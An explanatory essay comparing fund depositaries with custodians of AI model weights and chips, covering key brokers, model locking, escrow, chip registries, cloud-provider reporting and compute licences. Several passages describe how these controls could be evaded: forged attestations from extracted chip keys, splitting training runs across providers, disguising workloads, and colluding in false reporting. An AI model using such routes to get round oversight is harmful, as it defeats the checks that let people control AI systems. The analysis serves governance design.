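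Letting the OEIC hold title has two advantages. If the manager or one of its affiliates collapsed, the building would not be in the failed company's name. The fund could also replace its depositary without paying to re-register every building. But the manager is usually the OEIC's sole director, so it would control the legal owner, and the restriction on the register would be the main safeguard against an improper sale.

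The trade body's solution might also weaken the safety laws. The OEIC would be the owner, and its sole director would be the manager, which is itself a company. The people who run the manager would be a further level away and might escape liability. The FCA's plan avoids this by requiring a company with a human director, so Parliament would probably need to address the problem if it adopted that solution instead.

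OEICs may not need a new Act. Bungay reads regulation 5 of the OEIC Regulations as allowing the FCA to drop the requirement to hold title while keeping the depositary's other duties. The FCA thinks using this power would remove the safekeeping duties as well. If Bungay is right, the FCA could adopt much of the trade body's plan for OEICs on its own authority.

The most immediate practical question is whether anyone would agree to be the legal owner. The FCA assumes that the manager's staff would willingly become directors of the affiliate for no extra pay, because they control the things that could lead to a prosecution. Real Estate:UK's members had not confirmed that they would. They were worried about the cost of the new arrangements, and Bungay suggested that the FCA ask managers directly before going ahead. If managers refused, depositaries would still hold title to the buildings.

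Managers also complained of what Bungay calls "depositary creep". They say depositaries have been demanding a day-to-day role in funds' property dealings, which raises fees and delays sales. Bungay accepts that the new liabilities may explain some of this, but doubts that depositaries would give up the extra work once someone else held the title. The complaint is one-sided, since managers have an interest in lighter oversight, and a firm that could be prosecuted over a building has good reason to want to know more about it.

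The consultation closed on 9 July 2026, and the FCA does not appear to have made final rules by early December. Its *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) lists the rules its board made in June and July, and none came from this consultation. The FCA had said it intended to make the changes as soon as possible, but it also asked whether firms would rather wait for its wider reform of the AIF rules. According to Buzzacott's *The most anticipated consultation for UK asset managers in a decade*, that reform should take effect in 2028.

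### The same problem with data centres and models

An AI custodian could face the same problem as the depositaries if a law attached duties to the owner of a data centre or a model. Suppose a custodian held title to a model, and Parliament made a model's owner responsible for preventing its use in cyberattacks. The developer's engineers might loosen a safeguard, and criminals might use the model to attack a hospital before the custodian heard about the change. By then, the custodian could already have committed an offence. For a data centre, the problem could arise even without a new law, because its owner may already have fire and building safety duties.

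A custodian in this position would need real control over the system, an indemnity from the developer, or an exemption from the law.

Control would have to go well beyond a veto over sales. A depositary's power to approve the purchase or sale of a building does not ensure that the building's fire alarm is inspected. To prevent the attack on the hospital, the custodian would have to approve changes to safeguards before they took effect and monitor customers' use of the model around the clock. It would need many of the same specialists as the developer. Because it would be helping to run the system it was supposed to check, someone else would have to check the custodian. A power to shut the model down would require fewer resources, but it would help only if the custodian noticed the danger in time and was willing to cut off every legitimate customer as well.

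An indemnity is the developer's promise to repay what the custodian has to pay out. It could work well for small and predictable costs, such as a fine of a few hundred thousand pounds for a late safety report. It would be much less reliable after a disaster. If an accident caused £5 billion of damage, the developer would face claims of its own and might be insolvent by the time the custodian asked to be repaid. Insurance or money set aside in advance would help, up to whatever limit the insurer or the developer agreed, but neither these nor an indemnity would protect a director from prison.

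The indemnity should also exclude the custodian's own mistakes, or the custodian would have less reason to be careful. The FCA's consultation proposes a similar limit for retail property funds. When such a fund buys a building, the seller often wants a guarantee that the fund will meet certain obligations. The fund or its depositary could give one, but the fund's assets could not be used to pay for a failure caused by the depositary's own negligence. A developer could similarly agree to cover the costs of ownership but not the cost of a custodian giving a decryption key to the wrong person.

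An exemption would fit the custodian's role best, because a custodian has no practical way to perform an operator's duties, but it would require legislation. The custodian and the developer can decide by contract who pays a bill, but they cannot waive a criminal law. The FCA could not rewrite the safety laws either, so it proposed changing who owned the buildings.

If the law placed duties only on owners and then exempted custodians, a developer could hand title to a custodian and carry on as before, leaving nobody responsible. The exemption would have to move the duties to whichever firm trains, changes or runs the model, and that firm would need identifiable people in charge. The custodian would still be responsible for its own work, such as guarding the files and reporting what it found.

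The custodian could also avoid the problem by not taking title. Under a version of the FCA's plan, a company in the developer's group would own the model or data centre, hold it on trust for the custodian, and need the custodian's consent to transfer it. This would put liability and control in the same group. It might work fairly well for a data centre, since a building can't be copied and a veto over its title prevents most of the ways an owner could misappropriate it. But it would work badly for a model, because an engineer can copy the weights in an afternoon without transferring title.

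## Custody of model weights: ownership in law and control by keys

A depositary's title to an office block depends on an entry in the land register, but no register records who owns model weights, and English law probably does not treat weights as something anyone can own. A custodian's power over a model would therefore have to come mostly from encryption, which makes copies of the weights useless to anyone without the key.

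### Whether anyone can own a set of weights

English law has traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, meaning property other than land. A thing in possession is a physical object. A thing in action is a right that the holder can enforce only through the courts, such as a debt or a share in a company. *Digital assets as personal property*, a 2024 consultation by the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, explains that property status matters because property rights bind everyone, whereas a contract binds only its parties. Claims in an insolvency or under a trust also often depend on property rights.

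Computer files fit neither category well. The leading case is *Your Response v Datateam*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2014. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. When the two firms fell out, Your Response claimed a lien over the database. A lien is a right to keep a customer's belongings until the customer pays, such as a dry cleaner or car mechanic has, as CMS's *Tangible vs intangible* explains. The judges rejected the claim because, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they held that a firm can control electronic information but cannot possess it, although they admitted that a wider rule would have had benefits.

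An AI custodian could not claim a lien on model weights merely because it held the files. If a developer stopped paying and demanded the weights back, the custodian could refuse only if a contract or statute allowed it to.

Calling the custodian the owner of the weights in a contract might not help much. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* warned contract drafters against meaningless statements, such as that a project's results "belong" to its sponsor. A clause saying that the weights "belong" to a custodian could be just as meaningless, at least against anyone who had not signed the contract.

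Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025, a digital or electronic thing can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. The Act does not list what qualifies, so the courts will have to decide.

Weights will probably fail the test for property that the Law Commission found most helpful, which is whether one person's use of a thing interferes with another's. The Commission's example of something that passes is a Game Boy, which Bob cannot play while Alice does. A bitcoin also passes, because the network stops its holder from spending it twice. Bob can use his copy of an ordinary file without affecting Alice's, so the Commission concluded that normal digital files, as currently designed, cannot be property. In a later report it added that "pure information", meaning information apart from whatever records it, would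 never qualify (Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*). Value is only one of the features that courts consider, even though a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of pounds on a set of weights.

The Commission deliberately left the boundary to the courts, which could still rule in unexpected ways. Parliament has also made exceptions before. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 lets people possess certain electronic shipping and trade documents if the system holding them reproduces the important properties of paper. Weights on a laptop would not meet a test like that, but weights that could run only on one sealed machine might come closer.

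### Copyright, confidentiality and the Getty case

Copyright would be the nearest thing to title. An owner can transfer it in writing, and the new owner can sue people who copy the work. A developer could transfer the copyright in its weights to a custodian and take back a licence to use them. If the developer then became insolvent, the copyright would not be among its assets, just as the shares a fund holds are not among its manager's assets.

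This plan's weakness is that nobody knows whether copyright protects weights. Copyright covers original works, but a training algorithm sets the weights, and no person chooses the individual numbers. Unusually, British legislation gives the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. But this rule applies only to certain kinds of work, so a court would first have to accept that several hundred billion numbers are a literary work or something similar.

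Database right is less promising. It protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data that people can look up item by item. A single weight means nothing by itself, and a developer creates its weights instead of collecting them.

The law of confidence probably gives developers their best protection. It lets them sue an employee who takes secret weights, or a rival that knowingly receives them. A custodian that accepted weights in confidence would owe the developer a duty to keep them secret, but that duty would not make it their owner. The protection largely disappears once the weights are on the public internet.

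*Getty Images v Stability AI* was the first detailed British ruling on one kind of copyright claim over model weights, but it did not decide whether weights are a database. Getty, which licenses photographs, argued that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, infringed the copyright in its pictures. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, so it dropped its claims about training, which also ended its database right claim (Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). The database right claim was about Getty's own collection of photographs, so it would not have settled whether weights are a database.

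The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability was liable for importing, possessing or dealing with an "infringing copy". On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But it found that Stable Diffusion contained no infringing copies of Getty's works (CMS). Getty argues that the law does not require an actual copy. A judge gave it permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

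The appeal could affect who is willing to hold weights, though it will not decide who owns them. If Getty's argument succeeded, a British custodian storing weights that a developer had trained abroad might be liable to photographers and authors, provided that it knew or had reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy. Depositaries of property funds complain of similar liability for the buildings they hold. A custodian that held only a key would have a stronger argument that it did not possess an infringing copy.

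### One register entry and many copies

When a depositary is the registered holder of a company's shares, the company pays it the dividends and counts its votes. Someone who photocopies the share certificate gets no dividends or votes, because a thief would have to change the register to take the shares.

A developer, by contrast, might keep the same model in 20 data centres, and every copy would work equally well. If the developer signed ownership over to a custodian and sent it a twenty-first copy, the other 20 would keep serving customers. An engineer who took another copy and rented enough chips could also run the model, regardless of who legally owned it. The custodian might win a lawsuit against the engineer but would have little hope of recovering copies from strangers in another country.

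Parliament could create the missing register entry by requiring a licence for each frontier model, with one entry per model on a public register, and requiring an independent custodian to hold the licence. Courts have already treated milk quotas, carbon emission allowances and waste management licences as property, and the law firm Wiggin lists all three among the things that meet the tests for the new category. Because each model would have only one licence, the custodian could have full legal title to it, and the developer's creditors could not sell it.

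A licence of this kind would determine who was allowed to run the model. It would be worth having because a large company with offices and customers in Britain would be reluctant to operate illegally. But it would not stop a thief or a foreign government, who would have a working copy and would ignore the register.

### Locking the weights during training

Encryption turns a file into data that only someone with the right key can read. People can still copy an encrypted model, but they can't use the copies without the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, which makes it easy to guard inside a special chip but also very easy to steal if it ever leaves one. A key is just information, so it probably isn't property either.

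The custodian's control depends on when encryption begins. A developer that trains a model in the ordinary way and encrypts it afterwards could keep an unencrypted copy. Model locking, the scheme described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, avoids this by encrypting the weights from the start.

The manufacturer would fit a secure processor between each AI chip and everything connected to it. The weights would be usable inside the chip, so the developer could train and test the model, but the processor would encrypt any weights leaving the chip. The outside body holding the decryption keys could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The proposal also allows a version in which several parties must agree to a release.

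In principle this would protect the outside body better than legal title, because the developer would never have a usable file to copy. But it would require hardware that does not exist. The paper estimates that the necessary research would take one to five years, and manufacturers would then have to adapt their chips. Governments would need to confine large or high-risk training runs to the new chips and inspect data centres for compliance, because developers could otherwise train on their old chips.

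The proposal also concedes that the lock does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. This is a serious gap, because testing a model and putting it to work can involve the same computation. A developer could have a locked model write software for its next model, or look for weaknesses in other companies' computers, and describe either as evaluation. The outside body would have to see what the model was being used for, which it cannot do just by holding a key.

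The body would also have to judge whether each model was safe enough to release. It could make this easier by checking only whether the developer had completed an agreed list of tests, but then it would rely on the quality of the list.

### Releasing a key only to approved machines

The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses chips that are already on sale. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a program so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. The standard is for developers whose customers want to run a valuable model on their own machines. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), a developer has no technical way to enforce its contract once the weights leave its data centre.

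The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and contains a policy on who may unlock them. Both the developer and a custodian sign it. The policy lists approved "measurements", which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software that will run the model. The encrypted weights can then go to the customer, but the key stays with a service called a key broker until the customer's machine passes a check:

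1. The machine asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip where the policy requires it, produces an attestation. This is signed evidence of what hardware and software is running, tied to the challenge.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them, whether the evidence is fresh, and whether the software matches the approved list.
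4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running program can read it. If anything differs, the broker withholds the key.

The one-time challenge stops a customer from changing the software and then reusing old evidence. The last step is meant to stop a machine that would fail the check from getting the key by passing on evidence from a machine that would pass.

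The program must also renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop serving the model and erase the key. This resembles the rule that closes a property fund unless its manager and depositary agree to keep it open. But if the broker went offline for a day, every customer whose permission ran out would lose the model, perhaps including hospitals that had done nothing wrong.

The published evidence so far is mostly about the standard's logic. The standard's test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and the reference software passes them all. In the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification. The cases use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check on AI chips entirely.

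The public demonstration is simpler still, running the broker and the customer's program together as one ordinary process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. When Siddique gave it the approved measurement, it released the placeholder, and when he changed the measurement, it did not. This is a useful check that the software follows its policy, but it doesn't test whether an attacker with access to the hardware could get the key.

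Pogorelec reported that OPAQUE has also run the exchange on real equipment, including an Nvidia H100 AI chip and confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. This is better evidence that the steps work together, but it does not yet show that they can protect a frontier model that is spread over dozens of chips and serves customers around the clock.

Two of the weaknesses would matter a great deal to a custodian. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce attestations that the broker cannot tell from genuine ones. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. The customer keeps the machines on its own premises, so it can spend as long as it likes attempting such an attack.

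The other weakness is that approved software may be unsafe, because a measurement shows only that a program is the one on the list. If approved software can export the weights, it will still be able to after the machine passes every check. Somebody has to read the code before approving it and again after each update. A custodian that just compared measurements with the list would be checking only the process, as Northern Trust did with Link's stress tests.

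### Who controls the key broker

In Siddique's account, the developer approves the software and the custodian runs the broker, the service that releases keys. The custodian has the real power because the broker accepts only manifests that the custodian has chosen to trust. Without that restriction, anyone could write a permissive policy, sign it and present it to the broker.

The custodian could be an independent body, but a digital signature can't show whether two signatories belong to the same corporate group. If a developer's subsidiary ran the broker, the same group would control both signatures. If the customer ran it, the developer would have to trust the firm that the standard is meant to restrain. An AI depositary would need a rule like the one for OEICs, which requires the depositary to be a separate authorised firm. It would also need to control its own broker and signing keys.

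An independent broker alone would not constrain the developer. Siddique told Help Net Security that the standard "protects the model from the customer". It takes effect when the weights leave the developer's servers, and until then the developer has them unencrypted. To protect the public from the developer, a custodian would have to put the developer's own machines under the same check and get some assurance that no unencrypted copy remained. Model locking could provide that assurance if the chips it requires existed. Combining model locking with a broker seems a more plausible design than either alone, because locked chips would prevent spare copies and the broker would decide which programs may use the weights.

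Suppose the developer became insolvent when the only remaining copies of the weights were encrypted and an independent custodian controlled the key. Without the key, the liquidator would have a nearly worthless file to sell. The custodian would be in a strong practical position, but the liquidator could ask a court to order it to cooperate, arguing that the key existed to let the company use its own model. Without a statute or a property right of its own, the custodian might lose.

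### Approving every computation

The secure enclave trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) gave an outside body a veto. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, provided the technical system, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

Anthropic could read the code that fed the Institute's biology questions to the model, but not the questions. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved.

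The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, not one of Anthropic's own. Both the model and the biology questions were public stand-ins for material that would have to be secret in a real test. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion weights and fits easily on a single chip. According to the paper, the basic research problems are solved, but the largest frontier models would probably need significant engineering work.

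The trial shows that a company and a government body can share control of a computation without trusting each other with their secrets. It is weaker evidence that the approach would work for custody, because Anthropic agreed to take part, and in OpenMined's projects so far the model's owner has been able to refuse any question. A depositary would be of little use if the manager could decline to be checked. The paper suggests legislation to cover owners who refuse.

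An outside tester would also want to know that the model in the enclave was the one customers were using. OpenMined's future systems could include a check against switching models, but for now the tester still has to rely on the developer's honesty. The custodian could help by comparing the fingerprint of the tested file with that of the file a key broker had unlocked for customers.

A deployed model might receive millions of questions a day, so the two sides could not jointly approve each request. They would have to approve the software once and let it run, as in the Weight Custody Manifest. The custodian would then no longer see what the model was asked to do.

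### Escrow and proof of retention

Software escrow is a much older way for a third party to hold a copy. Suppose a hospital buys rota software from a small supplier and worries that the supplier will go bust. The supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent under an agreement that all three sign. If a release event occurs, such as the supplier's insolvency or its failure to maintain the software, the agent gives the code to the hospital, which may use it to keep its system running. Until then, the agent does very little, though it might check that the deposit is complete and ask for a new one after each major update.

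A similar agreement could work for an AI model that customers would need to keep using if its developer closed. The deposit would have to include the software that runs the weights, and the agent would need to test the deposit by running the model on suitable chips and comparing its answers with those of the live version. Customers would also need somewhere to run the model once the agent released it, which most could not arrange at short notice.

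Software escrow is a poor model for restraining a developer. The supplier keeps a working copy and can use it freely, because the escrow agent can only give someone else access. That access helps a customer such as a hospital that depends on its supplier's rota software. But if an AI model could help people build weapons, every release of its weights would add to the danger, and the custodian's power to refuse a release would matter more than its power to make one. The agreement would also have to name a suitable recipient. A regulator or another developer with good security might be acceptable, but thousands of former customers would not be.

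If the aim is only to keep a model for later investigation, proof of retention makes a second copy unnecessary. In a simple version, the developer divides the file into blocks and registers a fingerprint calculated from all of them. An outsider then picks blocks at random, and the developer has to prove that it has each one. More elaborate versions let the developer prove this without revealing what the blocks contain.

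A small sample is enough to detect a large loss. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, a developer passes a test of *n* random blocks with probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of the blocks missing, the developer would pass a test of 460 blocks only about one time in 100. The developer can also store the file with some redundancy, so it can repair losses too small for the test to detect.

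By one estimate, storing a model of several terabytes would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backup copies, which is well under 0.1% of the cost of training it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Proofs of this kind would let outsiders check such a promise.

Proof-of-retention tests would not reveal how many other copies existed or who was using them. A fund depositary has to establish both that an asset exists and that nobody else has a claim to it, and these tests address only whether it exists. Even then, they could miss a problem. If the archived file were encrypted and the developer had lost the key, the developer would still pass every test with a file that nobody could use.

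### Whether a custodian gives thieves another target

The objection that a custodian gives thieves a second target is stronger or weaker depending on what the custodian has.

| Arrangement | What the outside body has | What a thief could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Software escrow | A complete copy | A model ready to run on suitable chips |
| Model locking | Decryption keys | The means to unlock weights stolen elsewhere |
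| Weight Custody Manifest | The key broker | The means to unlock weights stolen elsewhere |
| Enclave trial | A veto and its own test questions | The questions |
| Proof of retention | A fingerprint and a series of proofs | Nothing that would help to run the model |

The objection is strong against escrow. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and an independent 2% chance of stealing it from an escrow agent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is about 4% a year. The agent would have to be extremely secure for its copy to add no meaningful risk, and a small firm with modest fees probably would not be.

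A custodian can hold a key, or only a share of one, without holding any weights. A thief would then need both the developer's encrypted weights and the key. If half of the developer's 2% risk came from stored files, the chance of a thief stealing those files and the custodian's key in the same year would be 1% of 2%, or 0.02%. The other half of the risk would come from machines running the model, where the weights have to be usable, and the custodian's key would do little to reduce it. The total risk would therefore fall to just over 1%.

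These figures are invented, and the real risks would not be independent. A state that could break into a frontier developer might well break into its custodian too, and a flaw in one manufacturer's chips could expose both. The calculation also assumes that the developer has given up its own unencrypted copies. If it has kept one, a thief can take that copy without the custodian's key.

The reply seems right, though only for a custodian that never receives the weights. The arrangement creates a different risk, that the custodian might lose the key or be unable to use it in an emergency. If a fire destroyed the only key, a model that cost hundreds of millions of pounds to train would be lost. Backups would prevent this, but each would need guarding. Dividing the key among several holders, so that some of them could act without the rest, would reduce both risks.

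A custodian of keys would still have trouble with altered models. Changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint but leaves its behaviour almost the same, so a developer could easily get around a ban on a listed file. The custodian would instead have to keep a list of approved models and block machines from running any large model not on it. But the chips themselves would have to enforce that rule, including chips held by developers who would rather not take part.

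## Control of computing hardware by a third party

Chips are much better suited to custody than weights are. A custodian can count them, lock the building they are in and cut off their power. A stolen chip leaves a gap in a rack. A chip running at full capacity for one customer also can't serve anyone else.

A custodian that holds chips may not control how they are used, because people can use them from another continent. It could own every chip in a data centre and have the keys to the doors without knowing what the chips were computing. In much of the AI industry, different companies already own, run and use the chips.

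### Why chips are easier to track

Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Many of the steps in making them involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). These chips also make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a custody scheme could leave out phones, cars and office computers.

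A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Belfield expects the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a developer that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new ones, and each order is another chance for a government to impose conditions.

### Who controls the chips behind an OpenAI contract

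In July 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for its work for OpenAI. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which changed some of the terms, shows how many parties are involved.

The main borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, a special-purpose company (one that exists only to hold certain assets and debts). A sister company, Co. V, shares the debt and has taken over the relevant part of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. CoreWeave guarantees the loan. These companies are legally separate but hardly independent, since CoreWeave's chief executive signed the amendment for the main borrower, a holding company and CoreWeave.

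Co. VII probably owns most of the servers, because the loan pays for equipment and the lenders have security over the company's assets. The amendment does not settle the point, however. It lists "Dell GPU Servers" separately from the lenders' collateral, so someone else may own some of the machines. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.)

The building can belong to yet another company. At Denton, Texas, Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, is the builder and landlord, and CoreWeave planned to lease the capacity to OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). By January 2026, CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs running there (The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026)). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that by September the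 site had the computing power of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips and had cost $9.9 billion. Denton may not house the servers behind this particular loan, but it is an example of a site where the landlord is separate from the company running the servers.

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer and customer | The programs that run on the chips |
| CoreWeave | Cloud provider and guarantor | The machines, and customers' access to them |
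| Core Scientific (at Denton) | Landlord | The building |
| Co. VII and Co. V | Special-purpose borrowers | The OpenAI contract and, probably, title to most of the servers |
| The lenders | Creditors | Important changes to contracts, and what happens after a default |
| U.S. Bank Trust Company | Collateral agent | The lenders' security, on their instructions |

OpenAI has the most control over what the chips do. Its contract is for "bare metal" computing, in which the customer rents whole machines and usually installs its own software. CoreWeave can set limits by contract, and its *Master Services Agreement* includes an acceptable use policy. But a company that merely owns the servers, as Co. VII probably does, would learn nothing about OpenAI's work from owning them.

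### A "Depositary Bank" that is not a depositary

The collateral agent, U.S. Bank Trust Company, looks most like a depositary but is closer to a nominee. It is outside the CoreWeave group and holds rights over valuable assets for other people's benefit. However, it signed the amendment "at the written direction" of the lenders, who agreed that it had no responsibility for checking whether the amendment complied with the loan agreement. An OEIC's depositary could not exclude its duty of care in this way.

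The loan also has a "Depositary Bank", U.S. Bank National Association. In loan agreements, this term normally means the bank where the borrower keeps its accounts, and nothing in the amendment requires the bank to oversee the chips. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a separate loan in May uses the same term.

The lenders do most of the oversight themselves. The borrowers need consent from the banks that arranged the loan before making important changes to the OpenAI contract, as long as those banks still hold more than half of their original share. For several months, the main borrower also had to send monthly updates and try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm them. This is more practical supervision than a nominee would provide, but its purpose is to get the loan repaid, so a lender has no financial reason to object to a dangerous model if the payments keep coming.

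The loan terms would penalise a shutdown. Since February 2026, the amounts that the borrowers bill or receive under the OpenAI contract over three months must normally come to at least 85% of the forecast. If the forecast were $300 million, the minimum would be $255 million. If a custodian switched off the chips for one of the three months and OpenAI did not have to pay for that month, the total would be only $200 million. CoreWeave could cover the $55 million shortfall with its own money. But since 28 October 2026, it has been allowed to do this in at most three months out of any four, so a long shutdown could put the borrowers in default.

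Any custodian of chips would therefore have to agree with the lenders in advance about whose rights came first. In March 2026, CoreWeave raised another $8.5 billion through a loan secured by chips and a customer contract, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Lenders who thought a safety body might switch off their collateral would probably charge more or refuse to lend.

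The lenders' security over the borrower's shares in these loans might be worth copying. For the May 2026 loan of $3.1 billion, CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes security over all the shares in the borrower and nearly all of its assets. After a default, the lenders could in principle take over the company instead of removing servers one by one. An AI custodian could have a similar right that took effect after a serious safety breach. It would not need to own any chips before then, so it would avoid most of the liabilities of ownership.

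### Cloud providers as inspectors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving cloud providers a role like the one banks have in preventing money laundering. Providers would secure the hardware, keep records of who used it, verify what customers told regulators, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The scheme would also cover a developer's internal use of its own data centres.

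A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's code. It already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill. If a customer has *N* chips, each capable of *p* operations a second, and uses them at a fraction *u* of full speed for *t* seconds, the total number of operations is

*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t*

For example, 50,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 60 days, would perform about 10²⁶ operations. Electricity use, network traffic and counters inside the chips can improve the estimate and help show whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. On bare-metal machines, where the provider has less access to the software, it would probably have to rely mainly on power and network data.

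Providers cannot tell from this information which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. They can cut off a whole account, but as of 2024 they could not identify one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data. Confidential computing could eventually let a customer prove specific facts, such as that it ran a test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

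A developer might also try to stay below a reporting threshold by training for a month with one provider, then moving the half-trained model to another. The paper proposes that providers track how fast a customer can compute as well as its total computation, and share information with each other. A customer with 50,000 chips would then attract attention in its first week. Developers could also disguise their workloads, which the paper treats as an unsolved problem.

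The proposal built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained such models. But providers had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, and their duties did not cover American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed much of the plan's legal foundation. The technical part was less affected, because providers still measure their customers' use and can disconnect them.

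The main objection is that a cloud provider earns more when its customers use more. A fund depositary often earns more from a larger fund too, but it does not risk defaulting on a multibillion-dollar loan if the fund stops trading. A loan that CoreWeave announced in August 2026 may add to the pressure. It lasts about five years, but the customer contracts backing it average about three, so CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers to keep the money coming in. It can afford to lose a customer who breaks the rules if demand for chips is high, but has a strong reason to overlook the breach if demand is low.

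The conflict is worse when the provider and the developer are the same company, as with Google, or have close financial ties, as Amazon and Anthropic do. Heim and colleagues noted that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting. They suggested extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, and possibly limits on the closest partnerships.

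These remedies would help, but banks show that an intermediary can fall far short even under heavy regulation. The US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures in checking its customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the case as evidence that enforcement can be serious, but it is equally good evidence that a profitable customer can get past an intermediary that wants its business. A cloud provider seems better suited to supplying measurements to an independent custodian than to being the custodian.

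### Registries and random audits

Belfield proposes a registry that would give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and record every transfer from the factory until the chip is destroyed. No public record tracks model weights in this way. The registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The next step would be a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip turned up in a country that was not allowed to have it, the last registered holder would be held responsible, which would give resellers a good reason to check their buyers. Inspectors would also visit factories, suppliers and data centres at random to compare the chips with the records.

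Inspectors could detect a large diversion by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them. If an inspector picks 60 chips at random from the register and asks to see them, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be missing.

An inspector could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. If the inspector's computer was in Europe, a chip in China would take roughly 50 milliseconds or more longer to respond than one in Europe, because light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond. Belfield says the chip in China would take "a few microseconds longer", so the test should be easier than Belfield suggests, at least for distinguishing continents.

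A registry would leave the chips with their existing owners and would not reveal what the chips were computing. Belfield also describes a way to check whether a chip was busy, by sending it a challenge it could answer in time only if it was idle. That could expose an undeclared training run without revealing the developer's code, but it would not show whether a declared run was safe.

A registry alone also could not stop a computation. Governments could block a company or country from buying more chips, which might work over several years but would do little about a training run due to finish next week. As of late 2026, chipmakers have their own sales records, but no shared international registry of AI chips appears to exist.

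### Compute caps and licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes model locking among its tools and also proposes building limits into the chips. In the strongest version, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that would count the chip's operations and stop the chip before it exceeded an authorised total.

Developers could easily get around a simple limit on each chip by dividing a large training run among many chips. The paper describes a design in which every intermediate result carries a digital receipt for the computation that produced it. When one chip passes part of a half-trained model to another, the receipt goes with it. Adding up the receipts gives the total computation used to train the finished model across all the chips. This should work as long as every chip used is part of the scheme.

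The hardware does not exist yet, and according to the paper, the research will probably take several years. The paper gives a more optimistic assessment of offline licensing, which could use updates to the built-in software of existing chips. An outside body would issue each chip a licence for a fixed number of operations. When the chip reached that number, it would stop or slow down severely until its owner got a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a physical device, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

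Suppose a licence allows 10²¹ operations. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, would use up the licence in about 29 days. If the licensing body decided on the first day that a developer's training run was dangerous, it could refuse to renew the licence, but the chip might keep running for another four weeks. A one-day licence would allow a much faster response but, as with the key broker, a day's failure at the licensing body could shut down every chip it licensed.

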